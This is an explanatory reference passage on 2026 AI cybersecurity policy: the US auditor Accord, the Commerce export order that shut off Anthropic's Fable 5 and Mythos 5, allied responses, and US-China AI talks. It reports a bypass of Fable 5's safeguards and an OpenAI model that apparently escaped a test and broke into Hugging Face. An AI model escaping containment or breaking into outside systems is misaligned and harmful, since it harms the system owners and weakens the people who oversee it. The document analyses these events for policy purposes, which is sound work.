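The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, which the Director of National Intelligence chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has now agreed to do:

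| By the end of | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engaged an outside auditor, and published a timetable for its technical controls |
| January 2027 | Adopted minimum standards for the controls and, if possible, had independent directors check whether it is keeping to the Accord |

A company can meet the December deadline for auditors by signing a contract, because nothing sets a deadline for the auditors to finish. None of the five commitments defines the minimum standard, so two companies could both comply with very different protections. OpenAI already had four outside organisations assessing its models and safeguards by then, so it may have had to change little.

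The White House did specify one purpose of the controls, which is to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. That wording fits the summer's break-ins well, but it fits less well when a paying customer uses a model to hack a hospital, because the model is then doing what its user expects.

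### Should the government be able to stop a release?

Critics object that a developer can decline the review, or take part and then ignore the result. The secret threshold makes this worse, because voters and members of Congress cannot tell when a developer has released a model that the NSA considers dangerous. Five Democratic senators complained in 2026 that they could not work out how the administration judges such risks. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), says the order builds "significant institutional architecture" despite being voluntary. If so, Congress could use that structure for a compulsory review.

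Supporters of a voluntary system fear that compulsory approval would slow American companies while Chinese ones carried on. Sacks made this argument in June, after the government's requests to Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) quotes his warning that the country would depart from its strategy of encouraging innovation "at our peril". The risk depends a great deal on how long the delay is. A 13-day wait like GPT-5.6's would use up little of a lead of several months, while a long queue at a licensing office could use up most of it.

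The two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have proposed different rules. By June, OpenAI had published a plan for a federal evaluator that could test models but not block them. Eight days after OpenAI's plan, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Anthropic's system would let the government block the release of a model that failed its tests, or reverse a release that had already happened. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats this power as the central difference between the two plans.

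In November, Amodei went further in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed a law that would require leading developers to assess risks, undergo outside tests, and host evaluators inside their companies. It would also let the government block risky training as well as releases. He opposes a general pause, but suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers use a much stronger model to help build its successor.

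The invented example of a release decision earlier in this reference helps show how much the power to block a release matters. A developer earns $100 million from a release, and safeguards that cost it $10 million would prevent $120 million of expected losses to other people. Suppose any review or audit costs another $2 million.

| Developer's expected profit, $ million | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
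|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 90 |
| Review or audit with no power behind it | 98 | 88 |
| The same, but with a 20% chance that the government stops a release without safeguards | 78 | 88 |
| Mandatory review that allows a release only with safeguards | −2 | 88 |

An audit with no consequences costs the developer the same whether or not it buys the safeguards, so the developer still has a $10 million incentive to skip them. The audit can still help if it tells the developer's leaders about a danger they did not know of and they care about it. A bad report may also leak and drive customers away. The June order and the Accord both depend on effects like these because neither sets a penalty.

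The third row is closer to what OpenAI faced in June, when the review was voluntary but the government had just shown what else it could do. In the example, the safeguards are worth buying if the chance of a block is above 10%. But developers can't easily tell what would lead the government to carry out an unwritten threat. Officials might use it against a company because of a political quarrel, even if its models are no more dangerous than others, or spare a company they like.

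Mandatory review makes the developer account for outsiders' losses, but only as accurately as officials estimate them. In the example, an official who blocked the release even with the safeguards would make society $60 million worse off. Officials could easily make this mistake, because the public will blame them for a disastrous release but will hardly notice the flaws that went unfixed because a model never came out. Deciding whether to block training is harder still, since officials would have to judge a model that does not yet exist. But the power to block training would give them some control over models that a company never intends to release.

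None of these plans appears to add liability, which would put part of an attack's cost directly into the developer's accounts.

Sacks dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to control, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The worry has a sound basis, because a large company can absorb compliance costs much more easily than a small one. A $10 million requirement would take a tenth of the revenue in the example above, but most of the revenue of a developer expecting to earn $12 million. Anthropic would also gain if the rules held back a rival with weaker safeguards.

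But Amodei's plan applies to the leading developers, so it would mainly burden Anthropic and its largest competitors, and it would give officials the power to stop Anthropic's own models. A self-interested company might still accept those terms, so it would matter who pays for the tests, how quickly officials must decide, and at what level of ability the rules begin. Outsiders could at least read those details in a published law. Sacks's charge applies more strongly to the current framework, because three of the largest developers commented on a draft that most of their smaller competitors have never seen.

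## What happened when the United States cut off foreign access?

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from letting foreigners use its two newest models without a licence. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Public access to Claude Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The order probably removed little risk, because other models already on sale could do what had alarmed officials.

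### From release to shutdown and back

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, its less restricted version, to a few security partners. American and British officials had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to the think tank CEPA.

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times (2026) reprints its main sentence, which required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the letter also threatened prosecution. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Willison, who was sending Fable 5 a test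 message every minute, lost access at 9:59 that evening.

Anthropic's technical staff met officials in Washington the following Monday. On 26 June Lutnick partly relented and let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence. Reddie (2026) notes that the exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, since the government knew who would be using it.

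Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, while Anthropic was still working with officials to restore Mythos 5 to its other partners in the United States and abroad.

In a letter seen by Reuters, which DW summarises, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them. Anthropic published four commitments of its own:

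- Government testers get earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- Anthropic quickly tells officials about serious ways around its safeguards and shares its fixes.
- The company provides staff and computing power for joint research.
- It works with the government and other developers on a voluntary common standard.

Anthropic had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, so it is hard to say how much of this was due to the order. During the shutdown, the company trained a stricter classifier that blocks the technique behind the dispute in over 99% of cases.

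### A rule built for goods

Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Whether it needs one normally depends on the item, the destination and the customer. A manufacturer might be free to sell a machine tool to Canada but need permission to sell the same tool to China.

Sharing knowledge with a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. If an American company shows a controlled design to an Indian engineer at its office in Texas, the law treats this as an export to India, because the engineer could take the knowledge there and use it. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". The rule does not apply to foreigners with permanent residence in the United States.

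Commerce can impose a new licence requirement without public consultation by privately sending a company an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has regularly used such letters for chip sales to particular customers in China. A letter covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

A machine-tool maker has few enough customers to check each one before shipping. Anthropic said its models served hundreds of millions of people, and it had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time. Knowing users' locations would not have been enough, because a French citizen working in Boston counted as foreign. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* adds that many people reach a model through other companies' software or through automated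 agents. A sales team might be using Fable 5 without knowing it, and the company that built the team's software might not know which members are foreign.

Nobody can recall a machine tool once a hostile army has it, which is a good reason to stop the shipment first and investigate later. With Fable 5, Anthropic could still cut off a suspicious user after granting access. It could not take back answers the model had already given, so waiting to restrict access carried some risk, but much less than shipping a machine.

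### Is using a model an export?

The letter relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' hacking ability gave officials a factual basis for worrying that this might happen, but finds no precedent for using the second power against foreigners from every country.

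It is even less certain that using a model counts as exporting it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things that Commerce might try to control:

| What Commerce controls | Whom this affects | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign staff who work with them | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who receive them | Commerce must show that an answer is needed to develop or use some other controlled item |
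| Any use of the model | All foreign users | Using software remotely has not traditionally counted as an export |

Export controls on model weights have the clearest legal basis, but the June order covered any use of the models. Mayer Brown points to three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department's export bureau said that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

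The government could reply that access lets foreigners copy a model by training another on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with compiled software. Programmers can laboriously reconstruct source code from a compiled program, yet the rule on deemed exports does not cover compiled programs. The comparison is persuasive but perhaps not decisive, because American agencies now say that Chinese firms copy models on an industrial scale. However, if the risk of copying makes access an export, then access to nearly every American model that foreigners can use online would be an export too.

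Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued the government over the shutdown on 23 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). The government lifted the controls a week later, which gave Legion most of what it wanted, and no court appears to have ruled on the main question.

### Why did the government act?

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave a more specific account, which Rozenshtein reports. Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, but Anthropic refused. He said the bypass gave users something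 close to a working cyber weapon.

The partner was Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors. Amazon had no obvious interest in getting the model banned, so officials had reason to take its warning seriously.

Some reports also described worries about who could access Mythos 5. The Executive Brief's *White House export curbs on Anthropic’s Mythos followed China-access fears, Semafor reports* describes concern about a group linked to China. AInauten's *Encryption, spyware, and now Mythos*, a summary of a TechCrunch article, mentions a South Korean telecoms company that was a partner. Both accounts are second-hand, and the government has not publicly confirmed either.

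Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding. The company said the letter gave no specific details of the concern and officials had offered only verbal evidence. It had reviewed a demonstration that showed a few minor, previously known flaws. The statement does not mention any request to fix or withdraw the model, so it neither confirms nor denies Sacks's claim that officials made such a request first.

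Anthropic later acknowledged that Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. The company then gave the same problems to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but the government had Amazon's report and could have repeated the tests.

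The Commerce Department had treated Fable 5's safeguards as inadequate, but its own experts seem to have thought well of them. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, told members of Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When they asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to S&P Global. Anthropic says the centre tested the model's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

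Some critics suspected a political motive for the export order. President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models in February, after a quarrel over military contracts, and the Pentagon had then labelled the company a supply chain risk. Courts have disagreed about that label, in rulings that were not about the export order. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that a federal judge in California found the label retaliatory, while Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that a divided appeals court in Washington found it justified.

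The government treated Anthropic more harshly than its competitors, since GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. But it also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks later, which suggests that officials were genuinely worried about hacking. Anthropic had contributed to that worry. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

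### What did the order gain, and what did it cost?

If Anthropic's tests were right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to protect outsiders, because anyone who lost access could have used GPT-5.5 for the same purpose, and a Chinese intelligence service could have used a Chinese model. Mythos 5 was more dangerous because it lacked Fable's blocks. If a hostile group could reach it through a partner, the order removed a real risk, though Anthropic could also have removed that risk by cutting off the partner.

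Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* makes the best case for the government, arguing that officials who fear a dangerous leak should stop it first and debate the details later. This reasoning can justify a short shutdown even if the fear proves mistaken. In an example with invented numbers, officials see a 5% chance that the bypass will cause $100 million of harm a day, and the shutdown costs users $3 million a day. The expected harm is $5 million a day, so each day offline produces a net gain of $2 million. After three days, tests lower the chance to 1%. The expected harm falls to $1 million a day, and each further day offline produces a net loss of $2 million. An 18-day shutdown would therefore gain $6 million in the first three days and lose $30 million over the other fifteen.

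The real figures are unknown, but the tests that mattered seemed quick. Anthropic said on the first evening that it had already confirmed other models could do the same things. Officials were right to check this claim, but doing so should not have taken 18 days.

Defenders lost the use of both models. By 15 June, 76 security professionals had signed an open letter, quoted by PixelMind AI, that complained, "You’ve taken the best models away from the defenders." Even parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that allied countries' cyber abilities also suffered.

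These losses were real but easy to exaggerate. Fable 5 already blocked most hacking tasks, and users could switch to Opus 4.8. The order did not affect Anthropic's other models, so the company's security partners presumably still had Mythos Preview. If weaker models could do the work that worried officials, they could also do much of it for defenders. The biggest loss was probably in difficult searches for flaws, where Mythos 5 was better than anything else its users had.

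The order also hindered work on fixing the safeguards. Rozenshtein warned that a ban on foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed for that work. Anthropic's foreign employees had to wait two weeks for their exemption.

The shutdown was certainly expensive enough to give Anthropic a reason to care about harm to outsiders. But the cost depended on how alarmed officials were, and had little to do with how much harm the model could do. The shutdown may also discourage companies from reporting weaknesses to the government. After Amazon's researchers found a problem, Anthropic, in which Amazon had invested, lost its best products for over two weeks.

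### Narrower options

On 26 June, Commerce exempted vetted American organisations and Anthropic's staff. It could have done this on the first day, which would have kept Mythos 5 available to many of the defenders who needed it without reopening Fable 5 to the public.

The United States could also have limited the order to the countries it was worried about. This would have spared allies and most customers, but probably achieved little, because Anthropic already barred Chinese-controlled and Russian companies, and spies can lie about where they come from. The June order avoided that problem only because Anthropic had to shut out everyone.

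The best option would have been to order Anthropic to fix the reported weakness by a set date or face a shutdown. Sacks says officials did ask for a fix, so they may have felt they had run out of gentler options. But a request is easier to refuse than an order with a deadline, and Anthropic did produce a fix within three weeks. William Reinsch, a former head of export controls at Commerce, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that no technical fix is permanent. He is equally sceptical of strict controls, which have often pushed foreign buyers towards other suppliers.

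For future models, Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce publish a temporary control describing the abilities that concern it. Every developer would then know the rule in advance, and Commerce would have to treat equally capable models alike.

### Has Commerce written a general rule?

Commerce has since written a rule about remote access, but it covers chips and servers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre they know will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The rule restricts where the chips can go, so it leaves open whether using a model online is an export.

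The same rule removed AI model weights from the control list. The Biden administration had added them in January 2025, but the Trump administration had never enforced the entry. Commerce has therefore removed the control with the clearest legal basis and has not replaced it with one covering access to models. It has not publicly given up the power it claimed in June, and a developer whose model alarms officials could still receive a similar letter without warning.

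## How have other governments responded?

Governments outside the United States have mostly tested foreign models, negotiated for access to them, and funded domestic alternatives. The European Union also places legal duties on developers. No international agreement limits models' hacking ability.

### The position of a country without a frontier developer

Most countries have no company that can build a frontier model. Criminals and spies can still use foreign models to attack these countries, but local defenders can use the best models only as long as a foreign company and its government allow it. In 2022, before models could do much hacking, a ransomware campaign led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency. Attackers running a similar campaign today could use a downloaded model about as capable as Claude Mythos 5.

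Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that the June order showed how quickly Washington can withdraw it. They say hardly any country can solve this problem by training its own frontier model. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, and the cost of training a frontier model has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020. At that rate, a frontier training run that costs $100 million this year would cost $350 million next year and more than $1.2 billion the year after. A country could match the previous year's frontier model for much less, but its attackers may have the current one.

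Relying on another country's AI models has been compared with relying on its satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made civilian GPS less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, even though Europe was a US ally. The comparison probably understates the difficulty with AI, because a navigation satellite works for many years, while a frontier model falls behind within months.

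### What such a country can do

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend combining several cheaper measures, and training people who can run them:

| Measure | What it involves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access | Published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exemptions for allies | The producing country can break its promise or attach conditions |
| Running models at home | Computers under national control, for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | The chips are still foreign |
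| Open-weight fallback | A stored copy of a model, and regular practice in switching to it | It trails the best closed models |
| Pooled regional capacity | Neighbours share a supercomputer | They must agree who may use it in a crisis |
| Basic security | Patching, careful handling of passwords, and monitoring | It cannot stop every attack that uses an unknown flaw |

Guaranteed access is the only measure in the table that could give defenders the very best models, but it can require political concessions. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a partnership on AI. The GPS example suggests that even friendly countries don't fully trust promises of access.

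The open-weight fallback looks better now than when Woodward and Rogoyski wrote in August, because Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched Mythos 5 in British tests. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run the earlier Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3 billion to $5 billion, so 64 chips would cost about $2 million to $3 million at the same price per chip. A small country could afford several such systems, but they would be too expensive for a small hospital.

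The fallback also has political risks. China could stop its companies from publishing their best models, for instance after someone used one to attack Chinese interests. In July there were reports that the United States might restrict access to Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta and others publicly supported open models, arguing that defenders need abilities comparable to their attackers'. If Washington also pressed its allies to give up Chinese models, it could cut a country off from both its first choice and its fallback. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise keeping the weights on domestic machines, since a government can close a download site as easily as an online service.

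They think a poor country almost certainly gets more protection from spending on basic security than from spending on training models. The attacks they reviewed mostly used familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. Basic security has become a less complete defence since September, because GPT-6 Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in some hardened software. But the advice still seems right for most organisations, which take weeks to fix even the flaws that attackers are already using.

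### Is the dependence exaggerated?

Export controls on software may not keep any country locked out for long. The United States treated strong encryption as a munition in the 1990s, but had largely dropped the controls by 2000 because the knowledge had spread through academic papers and open-source code. Woodward and Rogoyski accept much of this argument, but argue that controls fail slowly. A country that loses access for six months while attackers improve is worse off during that time, even if the controls later collapse.

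They also consider whether hacking ability might level off, in which case an older model would stay good enough for longer, but they think it unwise to plan on this. Later results support them. In August they could still cite tests in which models failed to complete realistic attacks, but within weeks GPT-6 Astra had taken over a simulated network that its predecessor could not.

It is harder to say whether the June order was an aberration. Public access returned within three weeks, and American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so they have reason to resist another shutdown. But Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown they have it. The Commerce Department does not appear to have cut off another model since, but it has kept the power to do so. Even a small chance of another order justifies a cheap precaution like storing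 a model, but not spending billions on a national rival to Claude.

### Carney's warning and the G7

Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney made the same point two days after the June order. He was speaking to reporters in Ireland on his way to the G7 summit, though the Council on Foreign Relations describes his remarks as a warning to G7 leaders. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he said, according to Newsday (2026). He added that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be at fault if they failed to diversify.

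The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* reports that Carney, who used to run two central banks, likened reliance on a few models to the links between banks in 2008. The analogy is apt in that each company makes a sensible choice by building its work around the best available model, but if thousands choose the same one, they all lose it at once. However, a bank failure can also cause sound banks to fail, and nothing similar happened in June, when users could switch to older models.

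French President Emmanuel Macron likewise warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Developers can also limit a model without telling its users. The day before the order, Anthropic had apologised because Fable 5 was silently giving limited answers to users suspected of trying to copy it. Matthew Ferren argues in a Council on Foreign Relations article that allies will not adopt American models if a developer can quietly weaken them or Washington can withdraw them without warning.

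The summit settled little. Canada had already announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the biggest AI companies (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). At a lunch on 17 June, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI. Canada supported the idea, but the lunch produced no binding agreement (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). An alliance might protect its members against another sudden shutdown, but it would leave them dependent on the same few American companies.

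### Britain

Unlike most countries, Britain has a body that can evaluate foreign models, the AI Security Institute. The government learns from its tests what a model can do, and the results give developers a reason to take a danger seriously. But the institute is not a regulator, and testing a model does not guarantee that Britain will have access to it. British officials reviewed Fable 5 before its release, but British users still lost access to it three days after it was released.

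The National Cyber Security Centre argues that defenders must adopt AI at least as quickly as attackers do. It has published a plan called Cyber Shield, in which some AI agents would look for weaknesses while others defended the same systems in real time. Cyber Shield is still only a plan, and Woodward and Rogoyski caution that frontier models remain unreliable and hard to build safely into working systems.

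Britain is also spending to reduce its dependence on American AI. The government has committed £2 billion to increase public computing power for AI twentyfold by 2030, and British firms are building an open-weight national model. They are building it on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that draws only about 5 megawatts. A single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining exposure is mainly diplomatic, because spending more at home cannot guarantee that Washington will keep American models available.

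### The European Union

The EU has gone further than Britain in regulating developers. Since August 2025, its AI Act has placed extra duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe if those models carry "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. An accompanying voluntary code of practice lists cyber offence as one of four risks that companies must always assess if they sign.

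Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is more. For a developer with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million. The developer in the earlier invented example, deciding whether to spend $10 million on safeguards, would find them worth buying if they removed even a one-in-thirty chance of such a fine. Victims of an attack would not receive the money, but the developer would have a financial reason to consider them.

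These duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market, so they probably don't cover a research model like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. They do cover open-weight models with systemic risk, including Chinese ones offered in Europe, but fining a company doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

The EU has also had to negotiate for defensive access. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received Mythos 5 in September, three months after Anthropic's selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) adds that Anthropic had promised the access three months earlier and that ENISA still had no access to the newer Mythos 5.1.

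American export controls explain some of the delay, but Commerce had lifted them by the end of June. About two weeks before ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Mythos 5, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, a model that attackers could download and that was, by Anthropic's account, comparable to Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 was more capable, so ENISA's access was still useful, but much of the head start over attackers was gone.

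OpenAI moved faster. ENISA had GPT-6 Astra by 10 September, a week after the model went on sale, an EU spokesman said in AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). It is unclear whether the agency received the version with fewer refusals. The contrast suggests that how soon an ally can use a model depends heavily on the developer. A formal guarantee of access would be meant to reduce that dependence.

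To reduce this dependence, the EU plans several "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 AI chips each. In November the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, put the number at seven. SpaceX's largest American site alone has about 550,000 chips. Europe would still import the chips and pay roughly twice as much as the United States for industrial electricity.

### Japan, India and Australia

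Japan and India are investing in domestic AI, but their programmes are not mainly about hacking. Japan pays for selected domestic models and computers as a fallback while continuing to rely on global suppliers. India supports models such as Sarvam, trained on Indian languages, for use in health and education. These programmes could keep some services running if a foreign model became unavailable. They would be much less useful to a security team looking for hard-to-find software flaws, because a model that works well in Tamil is not necessarily good at analysing code.

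Australia joined the other Five Eyes members in their June advice to business leaders on patching and access controls. The advice includes steps for defenders but none for AI developers.

| Government | Measure | Whom it mainly targets |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Tests by the AI Security Institute | Developers, without compulsion |
| Britain | National Cyber Security Centre advice and Cyber Shield | Defenders |
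| EU | AI Act duties | Developers, with fines |
| EU | ENISA's access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra | Defenders |
| Japan and India | National models and computers | Users, who gain another supplier |
| Australia | Five Eyes advice | Defenders |

Most of these measures leave the developer's costs unchanged. That is understandable for a country with no frontier developer, since a small market depends more on a company in California than the company depends on it. The EU has more influence because few developers would willingly give up all their European customers.

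### China as producer and outsider

China makes the best open-weight models, but its companies cannot use the most restricted American models. Anthropic bars every firm under Chinese control. One contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* says the Chinese government worries that American companies will develop powerful hacking tools and withhold them from China, leaving Chinese telephone networks, infrastructure and logistics exposed. Carney's complaint is very similar, although Canada is an ally of the United States and China is its main rival.

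The exclusion also leaves people in other countries who own Chinese-made routers less protected. Kimi K3.1 Pro has reduced this disadvantage since November, but Chinese firms still lack a model known to match GPT-6 Astra.

China's rules target software makers and researchers. They require flaws to be reported to a ministry within two days, which can help the state organise repairs but also lets it learn of flaws that everyone else is still exposed to. American intelligence agencies are also tempted to keep useful flaws secret, though they usually have to find or buy them themselves. As AI models find more flaws, the Chinese government will learn of more of them through the reporting rule.

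Chinese researchers have also tested models for hacking ability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, covers eight Chinese and five American models. It distinguishes the ability to help a human attacker from the ability to carry out a whole attack, and the researchers built 32 practice environments to measure the second. In separate hacking puzzles, the models solved easy and moderate tasks quickly but failed at those requiring long planning. They often succeeded on the first try or not at all, because they were bad at correcting their own mistakes.

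Those results cover models available by the end of January 2026, before Mythos Preview, and are now badly out of date. They do show that Chinese and Western researchers have much the same concerns and use similar tests, which could make technical talks easier. The laboratory also had models repeatedly attack and repair the same systems, and reported that this improved the repairs.

So far, the Chinese government has let companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai publish very capable models. This gives Chinese developers influence abroad and gives other countries some protection against American restrictions. But criminals could also use the models to attack China, so that protection will last only as long as the government tolerates the risk.

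### What have the United States and China agreed?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of incidents, but not to limit AI models' hacking ability. Their first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly, partly because the delegations were poorly matched. Brookings describes an American team of technical experts facing Chinese political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026, this was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

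Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart official talks on AI (the Chinese statement is in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). In September they added a channel for reporting AI incidents. Wu describes a one-page Chinese statement with little detail and a summit without major breakthroughs (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Stan points out that the American fact sheet does not define an incident (*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

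The channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. Suppose an American developer's model escapes from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, but breaks into a Chinese power company instead of Hugging Face. Chinese investigators would see an attack coming from American computers and might reasonably blame the American government. A scholar at Tsinghua University has warned about this kind of misreading, according to the newsletter aisafetychina. The American government could correct it with a quick call, but only if it knew about the escape. In July, more than a week passed between the break-in and OpenAI's public disclosure, so the channel would work much better if developers had to tell their own government immediately.

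US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that a US-China dialogue on AI had begun, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Bessent also said that Trump and Xi agreed later that month that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement would not prevent either military from using a model to break into the other's networks if a person gave the order.

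### Why limits are hard to agree

Governments want this ability for themselves. The same model can find flaws in a country's own networks and in a rival's, so a state that gave up such models would weaken both its defence and its spying.

Mutual distrust makes this worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two rivals each gain 3 points if neither builds models for attack, and 1 point if both do. If only one builds them, it gains 5 and the other gets nothing. A state that secretly breaks an agreement not to build them gains 5 if it isn't caught. If it is caught, its rival starts building too, and both gain 1. With a chance *p* of being caught, cheating gains 5 − 4*p* on average. Keeping the agreement gains 3, which is better only if *p* is above one half.

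Inspectors would struggle to achieve even that. They can detect a nuclear test because it shakes the ground, but a data centre that trains a hacking model looks like any other. Inspectors would have to test a model to check it, and might learn which flaws in foreign systems its owner had found. A strict limit on hacking ability would also hold back ordinary coding assistants. The United States classifies its threshold for a dangerous model, so it could not write that threshold into a public treaty without revealing it.

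The American government also opposes international control in principle. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Carney took nearly the opposite view in November, calling the lack of global rules an "enormous risk", according to Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026). Countries that only use frontier models lose little by accepting limits on them, so they are keener on such rules than the countries that make the models.

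China and the United States could conceivably strike a bargain in which China holds back the weights of its most dangerous models and the United States lets Chinese companies use its best defensive tools. Brookings lists open models and Chinese access to American ones among the issues the dialogue has to address. But wider access would make it easier for Chinese firms to copy American models, and China would have to give up some of the influence it gains from open models.

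Governments may find it easier to agree on limits on what they can attack than on limits on AI models, because an attack on a hospital can be noticed without inspecting a data centre. In 2015 a United Nations group that included the United States, China and Russia agreed that states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure in peacetime. That norm is voluntary, and it is often hard to prove who broke it. It also does little about criminals or a model that escapes from a test.

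The Tsinghua scholar calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and prefers narrower steps, such as exchanges on how to test models and joint exercises for AI emergencies. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, also argues that the two countries can cooperate in practical ways while they compete. Woodward and Rogoyski would add rules to preserve defenders' access in an emergency. Neither country would have to give up a model to take these steps, and the two governments could begin by agreeing on what counts as an incident.
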